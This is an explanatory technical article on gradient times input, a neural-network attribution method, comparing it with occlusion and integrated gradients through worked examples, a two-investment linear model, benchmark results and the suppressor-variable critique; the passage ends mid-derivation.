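# Gradient times input: a one-pass attribution method and the linear model behind it

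## What gradient times input computes and what it costs

Gradient times input is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It scores each number in the network's input by multiplying that number by the derivative of the output with respect to it. A positive score is supposed to mean that the number raised the output, a negative score that the number lowered it, and the score's size is supposed to show by how much. Computing all the scores takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, however large the input is. The scores are exactly right for a linear model. Neural networks are not linear, but the method treats them as if they were at one particular input, and most of its strengths and weaknesses come from this.

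Gradient times input treats a trained network as a function F that takes n numbers, x = (x_1, …, x_n), called features, and returns one number. In a colour photograph, a feature is the brightness of one colour at one pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector (a long list of numbers), and each coordinate of each vector is a feature. An attribution assigns each feature a signed number that represents its contribution to the output.

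The gradient is the list of the n derivatives ∂F/∂x_i. Each one is a rate: how fast the output moves, per unit, when feature i moves a little and all the others stay where they are. A rate is not yet a contribution. A feature can have a steep derivative and a value of zero, in which case there is nothing there to contribute. Multiplying by the value turns the rate into an amount, and that is the entire definition:

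R_i = x_i · ∂F/∂x_i

### The procedure

1. Run the network forwards on the input and keep the intermediate values.
2. Choose one number at the output end as F.
3. Run backwards from that number to the input, which gives the gradient.
4. Multiply the gradient by the input, feature by feature.

The third step is backpropagation, the same algorithm that trains networks. It applies the chain rule starting from the output: each operation in the network has a simple local derivative, and the backward pass multiplies these along every route from the output to a feature and adds up the routes. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of how programs compute derivatives, works through a function small enough to follow by hand:

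F(x_1, x_2) = ln(x_1) + x_1·x_2 − sin(x_2), at x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 5.

The forward pass gives 0.693 + 10 + 0.959 = 11.652. The backward pass adds up the local derivatives along each feature's paths to the output. For x_1, these are 1/2 through the logarithm and 5 through the product, so its derivative is 5.5. For x_2, they are 2 through the product and −cos 5, about −0.284, through the sine, so its derivative is 1.716. The survey's example ends with these derivatives. Step four multiplies each one by its input, which gives scores of 2 × 5.5 = 11 for x_1 and 5 × 1.716 = 8.58 for x_2. The scores add up to 19.58, well above the output of 11.652, so they do not in general divide up the output.

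In step two, F can be either a logit or a probability. A classifier ends with one score per class, called a logit, and usually then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. The logit is the usual choice, partly because the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed this out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they were generating images that maximise a class, but it also applies to explaining a given image. Probabilities also flatten out. In a two-class model, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Using the probability as F multiplies every attribution by that factor, so attributions shrink as the model becomes more confident. To avoid this sort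 of attenuation, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, advise working from the values before the final softmax or sigmoid.

Attributing a logit gives credit to a feature that raises all the logits equally, even though such a feature leaves every probability unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from each last-layer weight its average over the classes, which explains the difference between the class's logit and the mean logit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead define F as a function with values between 0 and 1. Two attribution maps for the same network and image can therefore differ simply because they explain different outputs.

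People usually want one score per pixel or per word, not one per feature. For a pixel, Shrikumar and colleagues add the scores of the three colour channels. The sum is the derivative of the output with respect to a factor that scales all three channels together, evaluated at 1. Adding the scores also leaves the total over the image unchanged. However, positive and negative scores can cancel, so a pixel with channel scores of +2, −2 and 0 appears irrelevant. Simonyan and colleagues, who used the gradient without multiplying by the input, took the largest absolute value among the channels instead, which avoids cancellation but discards the signs.

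A word's score is the sum of gradient times input over the coordinates of its vector, which is the dot product of the vector with its gradient. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) derive this score by representing a word as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word's own place and zeros everywhere else. The network's first step multiplies this list by a matrix whose columns are the word vectors, which selects the word's column. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the 1 is the dot product. Multiplying this derivative by the input, which is 1, leaves it unchanged, so the per-word sum is also the gradient times input score for the word's entry in the list.

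### Baselines, and two methods to compare with

A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to an input in which the feature is missing. This input is called the baseline, written x̄, and is usually all zeros, such as a black image or a zero vector for every word. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the zero vector is not a valid input to a text model, but they defend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the extreme case of an unimportant word. Gradient times input implicitly uses a zero baseline, since x_i is the feature's difference from zero.

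With a baseline in hand one can ask for completeness, the property that the attributions add up to what the input changed:

R_1 + … + R_n = F(x) − F(x̄)

When the output at the baseline is close to zero, the feature scores in a complete attribution add up to approximately the output. Gradient times input is not complete in general.

The most direct alternative is occlusion: set one feature to the baseline, run the network again, and record the change.

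R_i = F(x) − F(x with x_i set to x̄_i)

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses this version as its benchmark, with one feature at a time and a zero baseline. A major advantage is that each score measures an actual change in the output.

The other alternative is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed to be complete. It moves the whole input along the straight line from baseline to input and averages the derivative on the way:

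R_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, an average over m equally spaced points approximates the integral. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and provides a way to check m, which is too small if the scores do not add up to roughly F(x) − F(x̄).

Ancona and colleagues noticed that occlusion has the same form, because the change in output from removing one feature equals x_i times the average derivative as that feature alone goes from zero to its value. With a zero baseline, all three methods therefore multiply x_i by a derivative with respect to x_i and differ only in where they evaluate it. They do not all give the same attributions for the earlier example, F = x_1·x_2 at (2, 5), where the output is 10, compared with 0 at the baseline.

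| Method | Where the derivative comes from | Scores for x_1 and x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | the input itself | 10 and 10 | 20 |
| Occlusion | average while feature i alone goes from 0 to x_i | 10 and 10 | 20 |
| Integrated gradients | average while all features go from 0 to x together | 5 and 5 | 10 |

Removing either factor eliminates the whole product, so the two methods that assign 10 to each feature correctly measure what would be lost without it. Only integrated gradients divides the 10 between the features. In a linear model the derivative is the same everywhere, so all three methods agree.

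### Why one backward pass is enough

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output backwards, so computing all n derivatives takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to run the network once, and that constant does not depend on n. Nudging each feature in turn and measuring the change in output would take n + 1 runs. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), a review, traces the key observation behind this bound, known as the cheap gradient principle, to Phil Wolfe. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, citing the textbook by Griewank and Walther, reports that the constant is always less than 6 and typically between 2 and 3.

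One backward pass can compute the derivatives for all the pixels because it reuses intermediate results. A pixel can affect the output only through the first hidden layer, so the backward pass computes the output's derivative with respect to each hidden unit once and uses it for every pixel. Wherever the forward pass multiplies by a matrix, the backward pass multiplies by its transpose, so the two passes do similar work at each layer.

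The survey also timed the gradient computation on a thermodynamics formula with an adjustable number of variables. At 50 variables, computing the gradient by backpropagation took 1.96 times as long as computing the function alone, and estimating it by nudging the variables took 28.63 times as long. From 8 variables upwards, the ratio for backpropagation stayed between about 2 and 2.3, while the ratio for nudging kept rising.

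For a 224 by 224 image, gradient times input takes about as much compute as two or three forward passes. Occluding one pixel at a time takes 50,176 forward passes plus the original one. Occluding larger patches takes fewer, but Ancona and colleagues show that the map then depends heavily on patch size, and the main subject stands out only with the larger patches. Integrated gradients falls in between. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calls, or roughly 40 to 900 forward passes, were enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 calls for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

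*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) timed several methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Gradient times input took 0.63 seconds per review, the same as the plain gradient to two decimal places. Integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds with only 16 steps. Value Zeroing, a relative of occlusion that blanks out the model's representations of words and reruns the model many times, took 45.20 seconds.

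Gradient times input takes little compute, but it has limitations. The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so in the worst case memory grows with the number of operations. Each backward pass gives the derivatives of only one output, so explaining m outputs takes m passes. This matters for a language model writing a long answer, because every generated word is a separate output. The method also requires access to the inside of the network, whereas occlusion needs only the model's scores.

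### Where the method came from

People multiplied coefficients by input values to measure each input's contribution before the idea was used on deep networks. Sundararajan and colleagues write that practitioners routinely do this with linear models when they debug a prediction. Gradient times input extends the idea to neural networks by using the gradient in place of the coefficients.

Before gradient times input, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed the gradient of the class probability as the explanation of a single prediction. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature slightly would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly. One application was drug discovery, where chemists have to decide how to modify a promising compound. A gradient suits this problem because it describes the effects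 of small changes. Simonyan and colleagues then applied the gradient to large image classifiers, using a single backward pass to produce a map of its absolute values. The maps were informative enough to locate objects. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, they gave a 46.4% error rate with a network trained without bounding boxes, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry.

Products of gradient and input appeared in work on text in 2014. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, score a sentence by the dot product of its vector with the gradient, and the later paper on salient sentences adds the derivation for words. Their version differentiates the training loss, with the true label set to the opposite of the network's prediction, whereas the present method differentiates a logit. It also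 takes absolute values for words. The method worked well as a summariser. In the later paper, Denil and colleagues cut film reviews down to the top-scoring fifth of their sentences, and a separate, simpler classifier still got the sentiment right 82.84% of the time, against 83.04% on full reviews and 73.20% on random sentences. This is evidence that the chosen sentences carry sentiment, but the test does not show whether the network itself relied on them.

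Gradient times input is usually credited to Shrikumar and colleagues, who mention it almost as an aside in their paper on DeepLIFT, a different technique that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. They remark that multiplying the gradient by the input greatly improves the maps, and they justify it as a first-order estimate of what would happen if the input went to zero. Their evidence for the improvement was thin, consisting of a figure of example images. Ancona and colleagues later raised the concern that multiplying a blurry map by a sharp photograph produces a sharp result, so it is unclear how much of the sharpness has anything to do with the network.

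Gradient times input is still used despite these problems. Toolkits for language models include it as standard, and Huang and Chan include it among the eight established methods and controls they compare with their own method. One of their tests keeps or blanks each word at random, with high-scoring words more likely to stay, and measures how much of the original prediction remains. Gradient times input was the only method to finish in the top three on both of the smaller models, but the five best averages on each model were within about 0.01 of one another. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, it came fourth. On the companion test, which removes the high-scoring words instead, its average was below that of random scores on one of the two smaller models and on the large one.

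## A linear model with two investments: where the attribution is exact

Gradient times input is easiest to judge on a model where each feature adds a fixed amount per unit. Ancona and colleagues use a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years, C, from the amounts put into two investments, x_1 and x_2:

C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2

The investor puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is the list of coefficients, 1.05 and 10, so it ranks the second investment first by almost ten to one. Gradient times input gives 100,000 × 1.05 = 105,000 for the first investment and 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 for the second, which reverses the order by about the same margin. (Ancona and colleagues print the last figure as 1,000, but this is a misprint, since their total of 115,000 requires 10,000.)

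### The next dollar and the present capital

Both rankings are correct, but they have different uses. The gradient shows where to invest the next dollar. An extra dollar in the second investment adds $10 to the final capital, while an extra dollar in the first adds only $1.05, however much the investor has already put into each. Gradient times input shows where the final $115,000 came from, and $105,000 of it came from the first investment.

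An investor who used the scores to decide where to put the next $1,000 would choose the first investment and end up with $1,050 instead of the $10,000 the second would return. An investor who used the gradient to explain the existing capital would give most of the credit to the second investment, which produced less than 9% of it.

Gradient times input does show how proportional changes in the investments affect the capital. If both investments grow by 1%, the first grows by $1,000 and adds $1,050 to the capital, while the second grows by $10 and adds $100. Each addition is 1% of that investment's score. The scores therefore rank features by the effect of equal percentage changes, while the gradient ranks them by the effect of equal absolute changes.

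This also makes the scores independent of the unit of measurement. If the investor records x_1 in thousands of dollars, its value becomes 100 and its coefficient becomes 1,050. Ranking by gradient now puts the first investment far ahead of the second, but the first investment's score is still 105,000. This is useful when features have no common unit, such as age and income, although moving a feature's zero point does change its score.

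Researchers disagree about whether a feature's attribution in a linear model should be its weight or its weight multiplied by its value. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, treat the weights as the features' contributions and introduce gradient times input separately, as a way to get less noisy maps. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that when a model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, a good explanation method should return that model. On a linear model, the plain gradient passes this test because it returns the weights, while gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues confirmed this with a linear regression that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For continuous features, they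 recommend the plain gradient or versions of the other gradient methods without the final multiplication, which reduces gradient times input to the plain gradient.

The test makes sense for someone who wants to understand the model, but it seems too strict for someone who wants to understand one prediction, because the weights alone don't show where the $115,000 came from. The scores lose little information, since anyone who also knows the amounts invested can divide each score by its amount to recover the weight, unless the amount is zero.

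Han and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports keeping both. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers on the life expectancy data, altered the features that each method ranked lowest, and measured how much the prediction moved. If a method is good, altering those features should barely change the prediction. When they replaced the features with zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and an averaged version of it were better, so which ranking is better depends on the kind of change one cares about.

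### A constant that no feature explains

Suppose the investor also keeps $5,000 in cash, which will still be $5,000 in ten years:

C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2 + 5,000

The predicted capital rises to $120,000. The derivative of a constant is zero, so the gradient stays the same and so do the scores. They still add up to 115,000, which is no longer the output. It is the output minus what the model predicts when the investor invests nothing:

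105,000 + 10,000 = 120,000 − 5,000 = F(x) − F(0)

The attributions correctly leave out the $5,000 in cash, because it is there at the baseline too. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog by the inventors of integrated gradients, explains that in any linear model, the coefficients times the input values add up to the prediction minus the intercept.

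The constant still has to go somewhere if the scores are to reproduce the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey, write the common form of additive explanations as

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1·z_1 + … + φ_n·z_n

Here z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ_i is the feature's score, and φ_0 is the output at the baseline. For the investor, g(z) = 5,000 + 105,000·z_1 + 10,000·z_2. Integrated gradients and several other popular methods share this form and differ in how they compute the scores. Gradient times input does not give φ_0, but we can get it by running the model once on the all-zero input.

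### Every removal comes out right

With the constant in place, the scores correctly predict what happens when the investor withdraws from either investment or from both.

| Investments set to zero | Predicted capital | Fall in capital | Sum of their scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 15,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| The second | 110,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both | 5,000 | 115,000 | 115,000 |

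The same holds for a linear model with any number of features. Write the model as

F(x) = b + w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n

The derivative with respect to x_i is w_i, so gradient times input gives R_i = w_i·x_i. Now take any set S of features and set them all to zero. Their terms vanish, and the intercept b and all the other terms stay as they were. Subtracting the new output from the old one therefore leaves only the terms that vanished:

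F(x) − F(x with S set to zero) = sum of w_i·x_i over S = sum of R_i over S

If S contains one feature, the equation means that the feature's score equals its occlusion score. If S contains every feature, the equation is completeness. There are 2^n possible sets of n features, so for a model with 20 features, the 20 scores and a constant correctly predict the output for 1,048,576 different inputs.

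The scores w_i·x_i are the only ones that predict every removal correctly. Removing feature i alone lowers the output by w_i·x_i, so the score for feature i has to equal that amount. Completeness by itself is a much weaker requirement. Giving each investment a score of 57,500 satisfies it, because the scores add up to 115,000, but these scores are badly wrong about what would happen if the investor withdrew from either one.

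In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) derive the same scores from three properties, without requiring a score to match the effect of removing that investment. The scores must be complete, a feature that never affects the output must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two models must be the sum of the scores for each. In the model 1.05·x_1, the second investment never affects the output and gets zero, so by completeness the first gets all 105,000. By the same reasoning, the second investment gets all 10,000 in the model 10·x_2. In a model that always returns 5,000, neither investment has any effect and both get zero. Adding the scores for the three models gives 105,000 and 10,000 again. Anyone who rejects these scores for a linear model must also reject the zero baseline or one of the three properties.

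Other attribution methods give the same scores on this model. The occlusion scores are the falls in capital in the first two rows of the table, and integrated gradients matches them because the derivatives are 1.05 and 10 at every point on its path. Han and colleagues find that LIME and KernelSHAP, which remove random sets of features and fit a linear model to the resulting outputs, also return weight times value. On a linear model, the only reason to prefer one of these methods is that it takes less computation.

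### Why other models fail the test

Ancona and colleagues call this requirement Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the scores in the set add up to the fall in output when all n are set to zero. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 on any model, because it scores each feature by the fall in output when that feature alone is set to zero. Integrated gradients satisfies the requirement for the set of all features, a property called completeness. In Proposition 4, Ancona and colleagues state that the methods they compare, including gradient times input, satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

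Attribution can't always be exact, because n scores have to meet 2^n − 1 conditions, one for each nonempty set of features. For example, take F = x_1·x_2 at x_1 = x_2 = 1. Setting either feature or both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores would have to satisfy R_1 = 1, R_2 = 1 and R_1 + R_2 = 1, which is impossible. Sarpong and Commey use this product to argue that two methods can disagree without either being mistaken.

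The "only if" in the proposition is true of the methods taken together but not of each one separately. For example, F = x_1² + x_2 has output 10 at x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 1. Occlusion gives 9 and 1, and setting both features to zero lowers the output by 10. Occlusion passes every test even though the model is not linear, because the features do not interact. Integrated gradients gives the same values. Gradient times input gives 3 × 6 = 18 and 1, but removing x_1 alone lowers the output by only 9.

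For gradient times input, the condition really does force the model to be linear, provided that the model is differentiable and the condition holds at every input. The argument has two steps:

1. Vary feature i alone and call the output g(t), where t is the feature's value. Sensitivity-1 requires t·g′(t) = g(t) − g(0). This makes the derivative of (g(t) − g(0))/t equal to zero, so that ratio is constant and g is a straight line. F is therefore a straight line in each feature separately, although products of different features are still possible.
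2. For any two features, F now has the form a + b·x_i + c·x_j + d·x_i·x_j, where a, b, c and d may depend on the remaining features. Setting both to zero lowers the output by b·x_i + c·x_j + d·x_i·x_j. The two scores add up to b·x_i + c·x_j + 2d·x_i·x_j. Sensitivity-2 therefore requires d to be zero, and since this applies to every pair, F contains no products.

So gradient times input is exact only if the model has no curvature and no interactions, whereas occlusion and integrated gradients can be exact with curvature as long as the features do not interact.

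### Replacing the network with its tangent

A neural network is not linear, but at any input x where it is differentiable there is a linear model that matches its output and its gradient there. This model is the tangent:

T(z) = F(x) + ∇F(x)·(z − x)

Here z is any input, ∇F(x) is the gradient at x, and the dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding up the results. The weights of T are the derivatives of F at x, so by the proofs above, the gradient-times-input scores x_i · ∂F/∂x_i are the only exact zero-baseline attribution of T. Any error in using these scores for the network comes from the difference between the network and its tangent T.

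For a given set of features, the error takes a simple form. Let x_S be the input with the features in S set to zero. The scores in S add up to T(x) − T(x_S), and T(x) equals F(x). Subtracting the network's actual fall in output, F(x) − F(x_S), gives

sum of scores in S − actual fall = F(x_S) − T(x_S)

The error is the difference between the network and its tangent, both evaluated at the input with those features removed. For F = x_1·x_2 at (2, 5), the tangent is T(z) = 5·z_1 + 2·z_2 − 10. With the first feature at zero, the tangent and the model both give 0, so that feature's score of 10 correctly gives the fall in output from removing it. With both features at zero, the tangent gives −10 and the model gives 0, so the scores add up to 20 although the output falls by only 10.

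Gradient times input is thus as good as the tangent's fit to the network at inputs with features missing. A tangent is most reliable very close to x, but blacking out part of a photograph or deleting a word is a large change, and the tangent may be inaccurate that far away.

Han and colleagues describe the same problem differently. They show that many attribution methods amount to fitting a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. For integrated gradients, the neighbourhood is every scaled-down copy of the input, from zero to full size. For gradient times input, it shrinks to copies at almost full size. They then prove that, for a nonlinear model, an explanation that fits closely in one neighbourhood always fits badly in some other one. No choice of method seems able to avoid this, so a user has to decide which inputs the explanation should be right about.

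The tangent interpretation is still standard. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which concerns language models, describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of the effect of varying the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the tangent is also part of the competing methods. Any attribution with their three properties equals the tangent's attribution plus the attribution of what the tangent leaves out. For a smooth model and a suitably stable method, they bound the second part by an amount that depends on the model's curvature and is zero when the model is linear. They take this as a reason that attribution methods tend to produce similar results. However, the bound also grows with the number of features, so it does not rule out large differences for a large image.

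### How near real networks come

Ancona and colleagues designed a test of how linear networks are in practice, in which they vary the number of features removed. A handwritten zero shows why the number matters. They used occlusion and integrated gradients to score the digit's pixels for a small network's classification, then set the pixels to zero one after another, starting with the highest scores. At first, following the occlusion ranking lowered the output faster, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking lowered it more. Integrated gradients had given high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. Ancona and colleagues suggest that no single pixel there matters much, because its neighbours carry the same information, but that removing several together lowers the output. A test that removes each pixel separately would miss this effect.

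In their full test, they draw 100 random sets of n features for a given input and a given n. For each set, they add up the features' scores and measure how far the output falls when all n are set to zero. They correlate the two lists of 100 numbers and average the correlation over about 1,000 inputs from each dataset. They repeat this for values of n from 1 to about 80% of all the features. Similar tests are still in use. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes essentially the same correlation under the name "fidelity".

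A high correlation is a weaker result than exactness. If a method doubled every correct score, each sum would be wrong by a factor of two, but the correlation would still be perfect. The test can show whether the scores distinguish sets that matter a lot from sets that matter a little, but not whether the amounts are right.

The network closest to a linear model, of those Ancona and colleagues tested, was a classifier that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. It turns each word into a vector of 32 numbers, passes the vectors through one hidden layer of 250 ReLU units, and produces a single output. All the methods gave equivalent results on it, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. They conclude that each word contributes to the output independently of its context. In such a model, "good" contributes the same amount whether or not "not" comes before it. A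 hidden layer of ReLUs can represent interactions between words, but this network makes very little use of them. This does not seem to have reduced its accuracy, since a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and can take context into account, reached the same 87.3%.

The result for handwritten digits is more limited. Gradient times input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did on a network that classified 98.1% of the test digits correctly. This network had two hidden layers of 512 units with the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends. Ancona and colleagues infer that the derivative at the input is close to its average as one pixel moves from zero to its actual value, so the output changes almost linearly with each pixel separately. This does not make the network linear, because pixels can still interact, and in all of their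 experiments the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as n increased. The pixel scale may also have brought the two methods closer together. Pixels ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so setting a pixel to zero, a mid-grey, never moved it by more than half of its range.

Large image classifiers are much further from linear. Ancona and colleagues tested Inception V3, a deep network for photographs, on 1,000 images, of which it classified 95.9% correctly. All the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect, so a user who sees a pixel marked as evidence against a class cannot be confident that removing it would raise the score for that class. The maps also looked noisy, with scores varying sharply between neighbouring pixels.

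Setting pixels to zero can create images unlike any the network has seen, so the output may fall because the image is strange and not because information is missing. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) address this by training the network further on images in which a random patch is sometimes blank. They then divide each test image into 16 patches, blank out one at a time, and measure the rank correlation between the fall in the logit and the sum of the scores in the patch. The correlation is 1 if the scores put the patches in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order is no better than random.

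On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gradient times input scored 0.07. Integrated gradients scored 0.196 with a zero baseline and 0.255 with a different baseline, the best result for any method on that network. The absolute value of the plain gradient scored 0.127, so multiplying by the input did not improve on the simpler method. Without the additional training, gradient times input scored 0.056, so the strangeness of the blanked images does not explain its low score. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Ancona and colleagues, because a patch is a block of neighbouring pixels rather than a random set, but they support the same conclusion.

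BagNet-33 with its own built-in attribution scored highest in the comparison, at 0.797. This network scores small patches of the image separately and averages the results, so it is close to a linear model whose features are patches. This structure makes the network less accurate. After the additional training, BagNet-33 classified 68.4% of the images correctly, compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues also compared ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers, and found that attribution methods scored lower on deeper networks.

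## An irrelevant feature and a shifted pixel scale: how exact attributions can mislead

In a linear model, gradient times input exactly predicts how the output changes when any set of features is set to zero. People often have other questions, such as which features carry information about the target or which part of a photograph the classifier recognised. The same scores can mislead them on those questions, even when the model has only two features.

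### A feature that only cancels noise

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, use data that follow a known rule:

x = y·(1, 0) + ε·(1, 1)

Here y is the quantity the model should predict, a number between −1 and 1, and ε is random noise unrelated to y. The first feature is y + ε and the second is ε alone. Two microphones would produce data like this if one picked up a voice and a background hum and the other only the hum. The example builds on a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues, who warned brain-imaging researchers that the weights of a linear model do not show where the signal is.

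The best linear model recovers y from this mixture. Its weights must map (1, 0) to 1 to preserve y, so w_1 = 1. They must also map (1, 1) to 0 to cancel the noise, so w_2 = −1. The model is F(x) = x_1 − x_2, which always equals y.

Suppose y = 0.5 and ε = 2. The input is (2.5, 2), the output is 0.5, and the scores are 2.5 and −2. The second feature's score is almost as large in magnitude as the first's, although x_2 alone contains no information about y. The scores also change with the noise, even when y and the output stay the same.

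| Noise ε | Input | Output | Gradient times input | Pattern-based attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2.5, 2) | 0.5 | 2.5 and −2 | 0.5 and 0 |
| 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| −3 | (−2.5, −3) | 0.5 | −2.5 and 3 | 0.5 and 0 |

In the last row, the only informative feature gets a negative score. The scores can be arbitrarily large. Noise of 200, for example, gives scores of 200.5 and −200 for the same output of 0.5.

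The last column comes from PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues propose as a remedy. It splits the input into a signal, y·(1, 0), and a distractor, ε·(1, 1), and gives scores only to the signal. The weights alone do not reveal which part is which. If the noise entered the data as ε·(1, 2), the best weights would be (1, −0.5), although the signal would still lie entirely in the first feature. The method therefore uses the training data to estimate the direction in which the input varies with the output:

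a = cov[x, y] / (w · cov[x, y])

The list cov[x, y] contains each feature's covariance with the output, which measures how much the two vary together. The first feature covaries with y and the second does not, so a = (1, 0). Each score is w_i·a_i·y, which gives 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and −1 × 0 × 0.5 = 0. Gradient times input gives the same scores plus the distractor's part:

(2.5, −2) = (0.5, 0) + (2, −2)

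The distractor's two scores cancel in the total, so checking for completeness does not detect them.

Kindermans and colleagues also looked for distractors in VGG16, an image classifier. They compared the direction of each unit's weights with a direction learned from data, and found that the learned direction captured more of the information about the unit's output. They infer that much of the network's computation goes to cancelling distractors, as in the two-feature model. The problem therefore probably affects real image classifiers, but this finding does not show how much distractors contribute to a typical map.

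### Is the score about the model or about the data?

The score of −2 can be defended, because the model does subtract x_2. If the second microphone breaks and returns zero, the output rises from 0.5 to 2.5, as the score predicts. An engineer who wants to know which sensors the system depends on should prefer −2 to 0.

In an earlier paper, *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016), the critics accept that gradient times input validly decomposes the function that a ReLU network computes, provided that each bias counts as an extra input. They object that the method treats everything in the input as signal. To see the effect, they added increasing amounts of noise to images of handwritten digits and classified them with a small network. The gradient times input maps were very crisp without noise but got worse as the noise increased, while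 the plain gradient maps stayed fairly stable. They judged the maps by eye and describe the evaluation as preliminary.

A better argument for the critics is that the removal is unrealistic. Setting x_2 to zero while x_1 stays at 2.5 describes a hum that reached only one microphone. In the real data, x_1 − x_2 equals y and stays between −1 and 1, but after the removal it is 2.5. If someone switches off the source of the hum, both features fall by 2 and the output stays at 0.5. The score of −2 is the exact effect of x_2 being present while x_1 is held fixed, but x_2 would disappear on its own only if a sensor failed.

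Gradient times input cannot show whether a feature is a distractor, because that depends on the distribution of the data, and the method uses only the model and one input. The same model, x_1 − x_2, could predict a firm's profit from its revenue and its costs. With revenue of 2.5 and costs of 2, the scores are again 2.5 and −2, but here −2 is a reasonable score for the costs. More generally, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the weights which cancel noise when features are correlated would combine separate pieces of information if the features were independent.

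Statisticians call a feature like x_2 a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target, but it improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects for age, and age gets a nonzero score. A doctor who sees this score might conclude that age affects the risk, or distrust a sound model because it seems to rely on something irrelevant. A large score for gender or race is similarly ambiguous, since the model may only be removing variation related to it from other features.

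They argue that people who use attributions to check models, discover new associations or choose treatments all assume that a feature gets a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property. The plain gradient, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and the common versions of SHAP all lack it, so switching between them does not help much. This is unsurprising, since on a linear model most of them return either the weight or the weight times the value. Wilming and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*, tested a range of methods on artificial data in which they knew every dependency, and found that most could not distinguish important features from suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) criticizes the field for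 never formally stating what problem an explanation should solve.

The property is too strong to define a correct attribution in general. Suppose that y = x_1·x_2, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The two features together determine y, but neither gives any information about it alone. A method with the statistical association property would have to score both features zero, leaving the output unexplained. This is a problem for the critics because one of the uses they discuss is finding interactions between genetic factors. The property seems reasonable as a warning against treating a score as evidence that a feature by itself is related to the target. It doesn't show that −2 is the wrong score when the question is about the model.

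Researchers are still trying to extend the pattern-based correction beyond linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, first approximate the model near one input with a linear model, using LIME, KernelSHAP or gradients, and then convert its weights into a pattern. They report that this gives fewer false positives than other methods on the XAI-TRIS benchmark. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test transforming the data to remove correlations between features. Both approaches need data as well as the model. Success on this benchmark matters most to someone who already agrees that suppressors should score zero.

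### Moving the zero of the scale

A score also depends on where a feature's scale puts zero. Take the linear model F(x) = b + w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n, and suppose that someone adds a fixed number m_i to each feature and corrects the intercept to match:

x′_i = x_i + m_i

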